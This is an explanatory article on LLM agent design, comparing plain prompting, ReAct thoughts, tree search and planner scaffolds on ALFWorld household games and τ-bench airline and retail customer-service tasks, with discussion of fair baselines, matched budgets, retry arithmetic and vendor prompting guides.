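# Tree Search, Planners and Plain Prompts in Language-Model Agents: What Each Adds on Multi-Step Tasks

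## Prompts, agent scaffolds and what a fair comparison needs

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program connects its output to something outside it, such as a web browser, a command line or a simulated kitchen, and returns what happened as more text. The two broad ways to improve an agent without retraining the model are to write a better prompt (the text the model receives) and to build more machinery around the model, such as a search over many possible next steps or a separate component that draws up a plan. Since about 2022, researchers have published many designs of the second kind, usually reporting that the new design beats a simpler one. It is often unclear how much of the gain comes from the machinery itself.

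### Tasks in several steps

These designs target sequential decision tasks, in which each action changes what the agent can do next. For example, suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent may move one uncovered block at a time. The shortest solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. If the agent instead put A on B right after moving C, it would meet half the goal at once, but it would have to take A off again before it could move B onto C.

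An exam question doesn't have this trap, because nothing the model writes while working on it changes the question. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in a survey of agent reasoning, between one-shot prediction from a fixed input and repeated interaction with a changing environment.

### What a prompt can contain

*Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of prompts in software repositories, starts from a list of six common components: a directive that states the task, examples, a required output format, a style, a role ("you are a customer support agent") and additional information. For an agent, the additional information can be long, such as an airline's refund rules. The examples can be long too, because an example of a multi-step task records a whole run, with every action and its result.

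A prompt can also use chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers or shows worked examples that do so. In 2022 this changed what models could do. Its effect is harder to isolate now because newer models write out their reasoning without being asked, as *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out. Developers go further with reasoning models, training them to work through a long chain of thought before they answer.

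A plain prompt gives the model only text, which may include instructions and examples. The only program around the model is the basic loop that runs its actions. Plain prompting is the natural baseline for any added scaffolding.

### The ReAct loop and the scaffold

The standard version of that loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which the model writes a thought, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ based on its context, the record of everything so far: $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. ReAct adds free-text thoughts to the permitted actions. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It only adds to the context for the next step.

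With the blocks, the model might write "A must end up on B, but B has to move first", then issue the command that moves B onto C, then read that the move succeeded. Yao and colleagues taught the model this format with one to six worked examples. For tasks with many actions, they let the model choose when to write a thought.

A scaffold is the code around a model that determines what the model is asked, which tools it has and what happens to its answers. Even the program that runs the loop is a small scaffold. Many 2026 papers call a scaffold a harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some writers use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles beforehand and "harness" for the software that runs it, but that the two overlap in practice. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures, which select what the model sees, process its actions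 and end the run. The model has no memory of earlier calls except what these procedures include in its input.

### Tree search

A ReAct agent follows one path, so if it puts block A on block B too early, it can recover only by noticing the mistake and using extra moves to fix it.

Tree search generates several possible next steps, scores them, continues from the best and can return to an earlier point when a branch goes badly. Tree of Thoughts, published in 2023, is the best-known version for language models. Once block C is on the table, a search would list "A onto B" and "B onto C" as candidates, score both, and expand the better one.

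The search then depends on the judge, the component that scores the options, which papers also call an evaluator or value function. The judge is often the same model under another prompt. If it gives "A onto B" the highest score because that move completes half the goal, the search goes down the wrong branch, and the agent has used several extra model calls to get there. To backtrack, the agent must also be able to return to an earlier state, which it can do after a line of reasoning but not after sending an email.

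### Three things called an LLM planner

The word "planner" covers at least three different arrangements, and results for one say little about the others.

In the simplest setup, the model writes a plan as a text list of actions or steps, which may then only remain in the context. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes a plain ReAct loop, a ReAct loop with the model's own plan in its prompt that can still depart from the plan, and a program that enforces the structure of the declared plan.

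In a planner-executor design, one model call writes the plan and others carry it out. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the example request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project". The planner turns it into two steps, going to the Contributors section and then finding and following the top contributor. The executor reads the page's code and turns each step into clicks. A fixed plan cannot name the contributor, because the name is unknown until the page opens. In the fuller version of the design, the planner therefore rewrites the plan after every executor step and carries the name forward. This takes many planner calls instead of one.

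The third arrangement hands the planning to a classical planner, a conventional search program with no language model. In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the model translates a problem from English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The planner then finds a sequence of actions, which the model translates back into English. PDDL splits a problem into two files. The domain file states which actions exist, what must hold before each one and what it changes. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In LLM+P a human expert supplies the domain file, and the model writes only the problem file. Its errors are typically in translation. In one example, GPT-4 invented a term that the domain file did not contain and did not state that one block was on the table.

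Given correct files and enough time, many classical planners are certain to find a plan if one exists. A high score for a system that uses one is therefore evidence that the model translates well, but almost no evidence about whether the model can plan. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) calls the translating role "LLM-as-formalizer" and the planning role "LLM-as-planner".

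### What else comes with a scaffold

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sort these improvements into tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better training data. They add that the categories overlap, and that scaffolds commonly generate several candidate solutions. A scaffold described as a planner or a search may therefore include the other four kinds of improvement, each of which can raise the score by itself.

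The most common source of unfairness is extra model calls. A search that considers five candidate steps and scores each three times makes fifteen scoring calls at every level of the tree. Davidson and colleagues found that the running cost of the techniques they reviewed ranged from unchanged to about a hundred times the original. With the same number of calls, a plain agent could have attempted the task many times.

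Unequal feedback on correctness is easier to miss. Suppose a coding scaffold runs the benchmark's own tests after each attempt and stops when they pass, while the baseline gets one attempt and no test results. Any method that retries would benefit from such feedback, with or without tree search.

Better tools have the same effect. If the agent with the planner also has a good search command while the baseline has to read files one at a time, the comparison measures the search command along with the planner.

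A scaffold can also contain knowledge of the task, usually a person's. LLM+P's domain file is an open and legitimate example, but such knowledge can be less visible in a prompt for the judge or a rule that filters out bad moves. Models can supply it too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models studied a task once and wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, and accuracy rose with the share of questions that fixed code answered (a correlation of 0.72). Such a scaffold can win by a wide margin without any search or planning.

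### The arithmetic of trying again

Best-of-n means running the same agent $n$ times independently and keeping one result, chosen by a judge or a test. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^n$. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time fails five times in a row with probability $0.7^5$, or 17%. With five tries and a perfect checker, it therefore scores 83% without any plan, tree or new instruction.

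That figure assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. At the other extreme, an agent that always solves the same three tasks in ten and never solves the rest also averages 30%, but retrying doesn't help it. Real agents fall in between. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a small model that solves problems in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard for the model, its chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 96%. The measured solve rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems.

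The checker matters as much. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a paper on repeated sampling, separates coverage, the share of problems with a correct answer somewhere among the tries, from precision, the ability to pick that answer out. Iyengar derives an exact formula for a checker that accepts correct answers at rate $\tau$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, when the system submits one of the accepted answers at random:

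$$S_n = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^n\right), \qquad a = \tau p, \quad s = \tau p + f(1-p).$$

The fraction $a/s$ is a ceiling that no number of tries can lift. For the agent with a 30% success rate, the formula gives:

| Checker | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Score with 5 tries | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Fairly good | 90% | 20% | 61% | 66% |
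| Lenient | 90% | 50% | 43% | 44% |
| None (accepts everything) | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Without a checker, a system can submit the most common answer among its tries. This works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If the wrong tries all give the same answer, voting among five tries lowers the score from 30% for a single try to 16%, because the correct answer must appear in at least three of the five.

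Repeated attempts help only when the agent can restart the task and users care only about the best result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three trials in a row only 42% of the time. For a customer service agent, pass^k is the relevant measure.

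### Reading a reported gain

A rise in success rate from 15% to 19% is a gain of 4 percentage points, or a relative gain of 27%, and papers report either figure. Percentage points are safer for comparing designs, because even a small improvement looks large as a relative gain when the baseline is low.

Beyond the unit, a reader needs answers to five questions:

- Which baseline did the researchers use? Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured the benefit of step-by-step prompting for one commercial model against two versions of a direct answer. It came to 2.7 points when they merely asked for a direct answer and 16.0 points when they forced one. Yao and colleagues built their baselines by deleting parts of the same worked examples, the thoughts in one case and the actions in another, which leaves less room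 for an accidentally weak opponent.
- Which model? The same scaffold can help one model and do little for another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept two kinds of comparison between models: one disclosed harness for every model, or a grid that varies models and harnesses together. The grid also shows whether the ranking of models flips from one harness to the next.
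- What budget did each side have? In a matched budget both sides may use the same number of attempts, tokens or dollars, and the same feedback. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, hold that a strategy counts as effective only if it beats a baseline of equal budget. They prefer tokens as the unit. Counting calls treats a call that reads a long web page the same as one that answers yes or no.
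- What feedback, tools and task knowledge did each side have? Here full equality can defeat the purpose, since some of these may belong to the design under test. *EvoX* (2026) deals with this by fixing outside conditions such as the model and the budget, and leaving each harness its native behaviour. That compares whole products fairly. It does not isolate the contribution of a planner inside one of them.
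- How many runs? Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the variation persisted at the setting that should make a model's output deterministic. An improvement of two or three points from a single run may therefore be noise. Smaller benchmarks are worse: on 100 tasks, a success rate of 30% carries a standard error of about 4.6 points.

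## Household tasks in ALFWorld: what the examples in a prompt do

ALFWorld is a collection of text games about household chores, and much of the early evidence for language-model agents comes from it. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built the games to match ALFRED, an older benchmark with the same chores in a visual simulator. The agent reads a list of the furniture in a room and a goal, such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. It types short commands to move around, open things, and take or put down objects. There are six kinds of task: placing an object, placing two, examining something under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before placing it. The standard test has 134 games in rooms that the training games do not use, and researchers usually stop an agent after 50 steps.

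An agent sees an object only after reaching its location, so much of the work is searching. In one worked example from the ReAct prompt, the task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet. The agent starts with a thought (find a spray bottle, take it, put it on the toilet), and the game returns "OK". In another thought, the agent lists likely places and decides to start with cabinet 1. The command "go to cabinet 1" reveals a cloth and some soap. Opening cabinet 2 reveals a candle and the spray bottle. After another thought, the agent takes the bottle, goes to the toilet and puts it there. If it had tried to place the bottle before picking it up, the game would have returned only "Nothing happens."

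### The original results

In 2022 Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on these games with Google's PaLM-540B. For each kind of task, they added written thoughts to three complete runs, then built six prompts, each containing two of those runs. The prompt for a heating task therefore contained two heating examples. The action-only baseline used the same runs without the thoughts.

The best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the games, the average one 57% and the worst 48%. The best action-only prompt solved 45%. Adding thoughts therefore raised the success rate by 26 points if we compare the best prompts of each kind, or by 12 points if we compare the average ReAct prompt with the best action-only prompt. BUTLER, an agent trained on about 100,000 expert runs for each kind of task, solved 37%. A version of GPT-3 solved 78.4% with the best ReAct prompt.

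The content of the thoughts seemed to matter too. Yao and colleagues tried thoughts that only restated the current goal and subgoal, and the best prompt of that type reached 53%.

Nobody outside Google could have rerun the main experiment behind these figures, because PaLM-540B was never public. In January 2024, OpenAI shut down the version of GPT-3 that was also tested, as Dutta and Hsiao (2024) point out in *Towards Autonomous Agents*. They ran eight small open models with the ReAct prompt for twelve hours each, and the models solved between 8% and 62% of the games they got through. Some repeatedly tried to take an object from the wrong place until they ran out of steps. One picked up a hand towel instead of the cloth the task called for, then repeatedly cleaned and placed the towel.

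### Changing the examples

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested which part of the prompt produced the gain by varying the worked examples and keeping the games the same. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct played all 134 games. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60, ten of each kind, to save money.

To test whether the position of the thoughts matters, the researchers moved all the thoughts in an example into one block at the start, followed by all the actions. They also made a version of this block without the names of objects and places.

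To test whether the content of the thoughts mattered, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. In other versions, they added failing commands to the example runs, with or without a comment explaining the failure.

To test how much the similarity between example and task matters, they replaced 36 names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", but kept the original names in the game. They also replaced one or both examples with runs of a different kind of task. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

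| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct examples | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| The same, with names removed | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed commands inserted | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failed commands, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
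| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| One example of another kind of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples of another kind of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

The clearest result is in the last row, where both examples came from another kind of task. GPT-4 solved none of its 60 games and Claude solved four. Replacing only one of the two examples lowered GPT-3.5-Instruct's score from 44.7% to 17.9% and GPT-4's from 23.3% to 16.6%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude did about as well as before. With six examples, one for each kind of task, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 32% and Claude 50%.

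Examples from related tasks also worked poorly. GPT-3.5-Instruct solved 52% of a set of tasks with matching examples, but only 9% when the task was to place two objects and the examples showed how to place one. On simple placing tasks, its success rate fell from 18% to 0% when the examples were heating tasks, even though a heating task includes picking something up and putting it down.

The evidence only partly supports the paper's conclusion that neither the placement nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance. The GPT models did about as well or better with placebo thoughts, which fits that conclusion, but Claude dropped from 56.6% to 30%. On 60 games, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so small differences in the Claude and GPT-4 columns mean little, but a drop of 26.6 points is probably real.

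The peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added an action-only baseline. Thoughts raised the share of games solved from 43.3% to 56.6% for Claude 3 Opus and from 44% to 50.7% for GPT-3.5-Instruct. They lowered it from 34.3% to 27.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 70.0% to 26.7% for a later version of GPT-4. The advantage that Yao and colleagues measured on PaLM did not carry over consistently to these models.

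### Where the gain came from

The ReAct prompt consists of a one-line instruction to interact with a household to solve a task, followed by two examples. (Verma and colleagues added notes on the format of actions for the Claude models.) The model therefore has to learn both the wording of the commands and the order of the steps from the examples. A heating example gives the full sequence: find the object, take it, go to the microwave, heat it, go to the destination, and put it down, so the model only has to substitute new names.

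Bhambri and colleagues observed that the models repeated the steps in the examples exactly. This explains why examples whose steps match the task can work even if the thoughts around those steps are empty, while examples with the wrong steps lead the model to take the wrong steps too.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a script that uses no language model. It visits the furniture in a fixed order, based on where objects of the target's type usually lay in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the target is there, and once it finds the target it follows a fixed template for that kind of task. The script solved all 134 games in 9.7 steps on average, while the hand-written expert that comes with ALFWorld solves 90.3%. A template and a sensible search order are therefore enough to solve these games. The matching examples in a prompt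 supply the template, and a language model already has a fair idea of where household objects are kept.

Using examples that match the task is legitimate, and a developer whose agent does six kinds of chore can write examples for all six. But this requires knowing in advance which kinds of task will come up. A high score obtained this way is weak evidence that the model can plan, or that it succeeded because it alternated thoughts with actions.

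### Do newer models still need the examples?

One objection to the 2024 study is that it tested models that were bad at following instructions. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) supports this objection for questions that a model answers in one go. It found that recent strong models reasoned as well without worked examples, which mainly served to show the expected output format. Weaker models could still benefit from them.

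Later models do better on ALFWorld with fewer examples in the prompt. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) used a single example. GPT-4o solved 76.1% of the 134 games with no thoughts, 85.1% with ReAct thoughts, and 85.8%, one game more than ReAct, when told to write a plan at the first step. The paper's own method, also called ReflAct, solved 93.3%. It asks the model to reflect on its current state in relation to the goal before each action, and its example contains thoughts of that type. ReflAct also beat ReAct with added modules such as Reflexion, which has the agent analyse its failures after a task.

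The gain from thoughts themselves still looks small and inconsistent. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) reran two of these conditions and got 78.4% for GPT-4o without thoughts and 80.6% with ReAct, a difference of three games. For GPT-4o-mini the gain was 1.5 points, compared with 9.7 in Kim and colleagues' test.

Prompts that give instructions but no worked examples are common in papers that train agents by reinforcement learning. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reproduces one in full. The prompt tells the model it is an expert agent, gives the task and the latest observation, lists every command the game currently allows, and asks the model to reason and then choose one.

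Models not trained on ALFWorld do badly with prompts of this sort. Chen and Chen found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, solved 18.7% of tasks. After reinforcement learning on ALFWorld, it solved 91.8% with the same prompt, so training can replace examples. Larger general models fall in between. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) lists 48.0% for GPT-4o and 60.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, among its prompted baselines. That is 28 to 37 points below what GPT-4o scored in Kim and colleagues' test with one example.

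In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini with a ReAct prompt solved 95.8% of the simple placing tasks and none of the cleaning tasks, for 38.8% overall. This also suggests that the model lacked some specific piece of procedure, such as how the game expects an agent to clean things, because a model that reasoned poorly in general would probably fail some tasks of every kind.

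Written instructions could supply that piece as well as examples can. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) have a second model read an agent's runs and rewrite the agent's instructions for future tasks of the same kind, without human-written examples. They trained the rewriting model on four kinds of ALFWorld task and tested it on the other two. It beat an untrained rewriter on most of the held-out kinds of task across ALFWorld and a second set of games.

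Newer models need fewer examples and don't depend on the ReAct format, but many of them still perform well below their ability when given only a short general instruction.

### How strong the baseline has to be

GPT-4o's scores depend heavily on the prompt and on the small program that reads the model's answers. None of these results involved training, search or a separate planner.

| Setup for GPT-4o | Games solved | Source |
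|---|---|---|
| ReAct examples, with a strict reading of the output | 0% | Bhambri and colleagues |
| Prompted baseline in a paper on training | 48.0% | *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* |
| One example, no thoughts | 76.1% | Kim and colleagues |
| One example, ReAct thoughts | 85.1% | Kim and colleagues |
| One example, thoughts about state and goal | 93.3% | Kim and colleagues |

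GPT-4o scored zero because it wrote justifications before its commands, so the game did not recognise them. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more forgiving parser, to treat all models alike. This rule is consistent, but the resulting score measures how well a model follows the format.

A low baseline can change a paper's conclusion. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning* compares its trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, at 91.4%, with GPT-4o at 48.0%, and concludes that task-specific training can surpass general-purpose large models. A year earlier, GPT-4o had reached 93.3% with one example and a better instruction. The 48.0% figure was second-hand. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) lists the same score and takes it from a 2025 paper.

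A weak baseline prompt can also make an added planner look more useful than it is. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports 97% for its planning scaffold and 61% for ReAct, both with Qwen3-235B. Yet Kim and colleagues got 81.3% from ReAct with Llama 3.1 70B, an older and much smaller model, so a good part of the 36-point gap may come from a weak ReAct prompt. The *Embodied Task Planning* paper gives no ReAct score for Gemini 2.5 Flash or the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, because both kept producing commands that the game rejected. Explaining the format more clearly or using a better parser might have fixed that.

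*HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly edits an agent's scaffold, including the prompt, based on the agent's runs. On ALFWorld, this added 11.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 44.0 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which gives an idea of how much performance a default setup can leave unused. Across the paper's benchmarks, the system most often changed the information the model received at each step and the tools it could use, so better wording may not explain all of the gain.

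A fair prompt baseline on ALFWorld therefore needs a parser that accepts any clear command, and either a matching example or a written procedure for each kind of task. Researchers should try several wordings of the prompt on games outside the test set, with about as much effort as they put into the scaffold. The baseline and the scaffolded agent should also see the same list of allowed commands, because the list can reveal where objects are. For example, it includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the bowl is there. Chen and Chen's script solved every game by reading that list and ignoring the game's descriptions.

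Good baselines already score so close to 100% on this benchmark that there is little improvement left to measure. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) reports 98.7% for its method and 98.3% for an earlier one, a difference of about half a game out of 134, and the fixed script scores 100%. When Chen and Chen made 30% of the commands that handle objects fail without effect, the script fell to 33.6%. Adding one rule, to repeat any command that returned "Nothing happens", brought it back to 100%.

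## Airline customer service in τ-bench: what written instructions add

The worked examples in an ALFWorld prompt mainly showed the model which steps a chore takes. A customer service agent can guess roughly how to cancel a flight, but not which cancellations a particular airline refunds. It needs the airline's rules, and the simplest way to provide them is to write them in the prompt.

### A customer, a database and a rulebook

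*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), built at the AI company Sierra, tests agents on 50 airline and 115 retail customer-service tasks. In each task, a second language model plays the customer and follows a script that the agent can't see. The agent reads a written policy and uses tools that look up or change records in a database. Six of the airline tools make changes, such as booking a flight or adding bags.

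For example, a customer may ask to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent must refuse, though it can offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. The tools block some violations, such as charging a card that isn't in the customer's profile, but not others. The agent enters how many bags the customer must pay for, and the tools accept a wrong number.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any figures they asked for. The program can still pass an agent that broke a rule, for instance by issuing the right return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

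An agent has little chance to recover from a mistake in these tasks. A retail order allows only one exchange, and in one run GPT-4o exchanged the first of two items, so it could no longer exchange the second. An agent also can't try several replies on a customer and keep the best one. Yao and colleagues therefore left out methods that learn from a failed attempt, and suggested that Tree of Thoughts might be too slow for a live conversation.

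### The pass^k measure

The pass^k measure, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, comes from Yao and colleagues. If researchers run each task $n$ times and $c$ of the runs succeed, they estimate its average over the tasks as

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The metric pass^k is the share of groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With three successes in five runs, pass^1 is 3/5. Three of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/10. With only three successes, pass^4 is zero.

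GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%, so a company could hardly rely on it. That is still far above the 2% ($0.61^8$) expected if every task were equally hard, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

### What the rules are worth

To measure how much the policy contributed, Yao and colleagues deleted it from the prompt. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks. The retail drop was smaller because the retail rules are close to common sense, and a model often does the right thing without reading them. The airline rules are more arbitrary; for example, the number of free bags depends on both the customer's membership tier and the cabin.

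GPT-3.5 solved about a tenth of the airline tasks with or without the policy, losing only 1.2 points without it, which suggests that written rules help only models strong enough to apply them.

The rules also cost money at every step, because the model rereads the whole prompt each time it acts. GPT-4o cost $0.38 per retail task, and 96% of that was for input text. Yao and colleagues attribute this share mainly to the long policy and tool descriptions.

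### Anthropic's "think" tool

Yao and colleagues also gave some agents a "think" function, which lets the model write down a thought between actions, but it didn't raise the scores. They suggested that developers had not trained most models for this kind of reasoning.

Anthropic's *The "think" tool*, a post from March 2025, reports better results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The description given to the model states that the tool "will not obtain new information or change the database". When the model calls it, the program only adds the model's text to the log. This is close to a ReAct thought, except that the model requests it like any other tool. The tool is meant to let the model stop and reason after new information arrives, such as a booking record, whereas extended thinking, the model's reasoning mode, takes place before the model starts to respond.

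Anthropic compared four setups on the airline tasks and three on the retail tasks. The table gives the percentages for $k=1$ and $k=5$.

| Setup (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Airline, pass^1 | Airline, pass^5 | Retail, pass^1 | Retail, pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.2 | 10.0 | 78.3 | 58.3 |
| Extended thinking | 41.2 | 16.0 | 77.0 | 54.8 |
| "Think" tool | 40.4 | 10.0 | 81.2 | 62.6 |
| "Think" tool and optimised prompt | 58.4 | 34.0 | not reported | not reported |

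These figures come from the tables in the post. The text of the post gives slightly different pass^1 scores for the airline tasks, 57.0% with the tool and prompt and 37.0% for the baseline, and Anthropic doesn't explain the mismatch. The gain is 25 points in the tables and 20 points in the text. Anthropic's headline figure, a 54% relative improvement, is calculated from the scores in the text.

On the airline tasks, the tool alone raised pass^1 by 7.2 points and left pass^5 unchanged. Adding the prompt raised pass^1 by another 18.0 points and pass^5 by 24.0 points. The airline scores are all consistent with five runs of each of the 50 tasks. If so, Claude solved 5 tasks in every run at baseline, 5 with the tool alone, and 17 with the tool and the prompt.

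With so few tasks, each pass^1 score has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, depending on how similar the five runs of a task are, so the tool's 7.2-point gain may be noise. The 24-point rise in pass^5 is about three standard errors, so it is probably not noise.

On the retail tasks, the tool alone added 2.9 points at $k=1$ and 4.3 at $k=5$, while extended thinking scored slightly below the baseline. Other agents show the same pattern. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison from Princeton University, higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 runs.

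### What the optimised prompt contained

The prompt tells Claude to use the tool as a scratchpad after it receives tool results and before it acts or replies. In the scratchpad, Claude should list the rules that apply to the request and check that it has all the information it needs, that the planned action follows the policy, and that the tool results are correct.

In one of the two worked examples that follow, a customer wants to cancel a flight. The model lists what it needs (the customer's ID, the reservation ID and the reason), then checks whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours and, if not, whether the ticket class and insurance allow a cancellation. It also checks that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip.

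The other example is a booking for three people with two checked bags each. A regular member gets one free bag per person, so the three extra bags cost $150, while silver and gold members pay nothing. The example then covers the payment rules, such as a limit of one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards per booking, and ends with a request for the customer to confirm.

Besides advising the model to think carefully, the prompt turns parts of the airline's policy into procedures for two common requests, much as the ALFWorld examples supplied the steps of a chore. Anthropic attributes the size of the gain to the complexity of the airline policy, and recommends examples specific to the developer's own use. Anthropic doesn't explain in the post how it arrived at the wording, or whether it tried out versions on the same 50 tasks.

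### The comparison Anthropic left out

Anthropic didn't test the optimised prompt without the tool. Such a prompt could have told Claude to write out the same checks as ordinary text before each action. Without this test, it's impossible to divide the 25 points between the tool and the instructions.

The prompt alone might have reached about 58%, making the tool unnecessary. Alternatively, Claude may tend to call tools one after another without writing anything in between, so that the instructions work only when a tool gives it an occasion to follow them. The results show that the prompt added 18 points to an agent that already had the tool, and that the tool added 7 points to an agent without the prompt. They don't show how much the tool adds to an agent that already has the prompt, which a developer would want to know before adding it.

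Extended thinking didn't get the optimised prompt either. So when Anthropic found that the tool with the prompt beat extended thinking, it was comparing a setup with detailed airline instructions to one without them.

The baseline may also have been low. Princeton's leaderboard page for the airline tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice without high reasoning effort, at 44% and 56%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the setups may differ from Anthropic's in other ways. But if the baseline were 56%, the tool and prompt, which reach 58%, would add only two points.

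Anthropic now recommends extended thinking over a separate "think" tool in most cases, explaining in a note later added to the post that extended thinking has improved.

### OpenAI's three instructions

OpenAI published a figure for instructions with no added tool, in its 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1, a model without a reasoning mode. It recommends three instructions for every agent:

- Keep going until the user's request is completely resolved before ending the turn.
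- Use tools to read files and gather information rather than guess.
- Plan extensively before each tool call and reflect on the results afterwards. (OpenAI calls this one optional.)

According to the guide, these instructions raised OpenAI's internal score on SWE-bench Verified "by close to 20%". SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and an agent solves one if its code change passes the project's tests.

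The guide doesn't give the baseline or specify whether "20%" means percentage points or a relative gain. It reports that GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems overall. If that is the score with the three instructions, the baseline was about 35% for a gain in percentage points, or about 46% for a relative gain. These estimates are uncertain because the prompt behind OpenAI's best score also contained an eight-step workflow with detailed advice on testing. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, and outsiders can't repeat its internal test.

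The guide reports separately that asking the model to plan explicitly raised the pass rate by 4%, again without specifying whether this is a relative increase or percentage points. If the effects of the three instructions add up, most of the gain came from the other two. This is plausible, because in an agent loop a reply without a tool call usually ends the run. A model that pauses to report progress or ask a question then fails the task, however good its reasoning, and a one-sentence instruction can prevent this.

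OpenAI's planning instruction is also the closest substitute for the test that Anthropic left out, because it asks for written reasoning between actions without a special tool. The planning instruction and the "think" tool by itself each had a small effect on coding problems. Anthropic compared 30 samples with the tool to 144 without it and found that the tool raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on SWE-bench by 1.6% on average. The large gain in the airline test appeared only when Anthropic added examples of how to apply the rules.

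### Advice for newer models

OpenAI's later guide, *Using GPT-5.1*, keeps the instruction to plan extensively, almost word for word, but only for the mode in which the model doesn't reason before it answers. OpenAI writes that the instruction can improve accuracy in that mode but gives no figure. In the same guide, OpenAI quotes part of its prompt for τ-bench, which tells the agent to be ready for several requests and to finish only once the customer confirms they are done.

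OpenAI gives the opposite advice for the next generation. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe a good result, the constraints and the available evidence. Older prompts often spelled out too much of the process because earlier models needed more help, according to the guide, and with GPT-5.5 this can add noise or make the answers mechanical. OpenAI now recommends step-by-step guidance only when the exact path matters. According to its *Model guidance*, GPT-6 Astra has no non-reasoning mode. The same document offers prompts for the GPT-6 models as a starting point for developers to evaluate.

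This advice concerns instructions about how to work. A reasoning model may no longer need a reminder to plan, but it can't deduce how many free bags a silver member gets. OpenAI still says prompts should include constraints of that kind.

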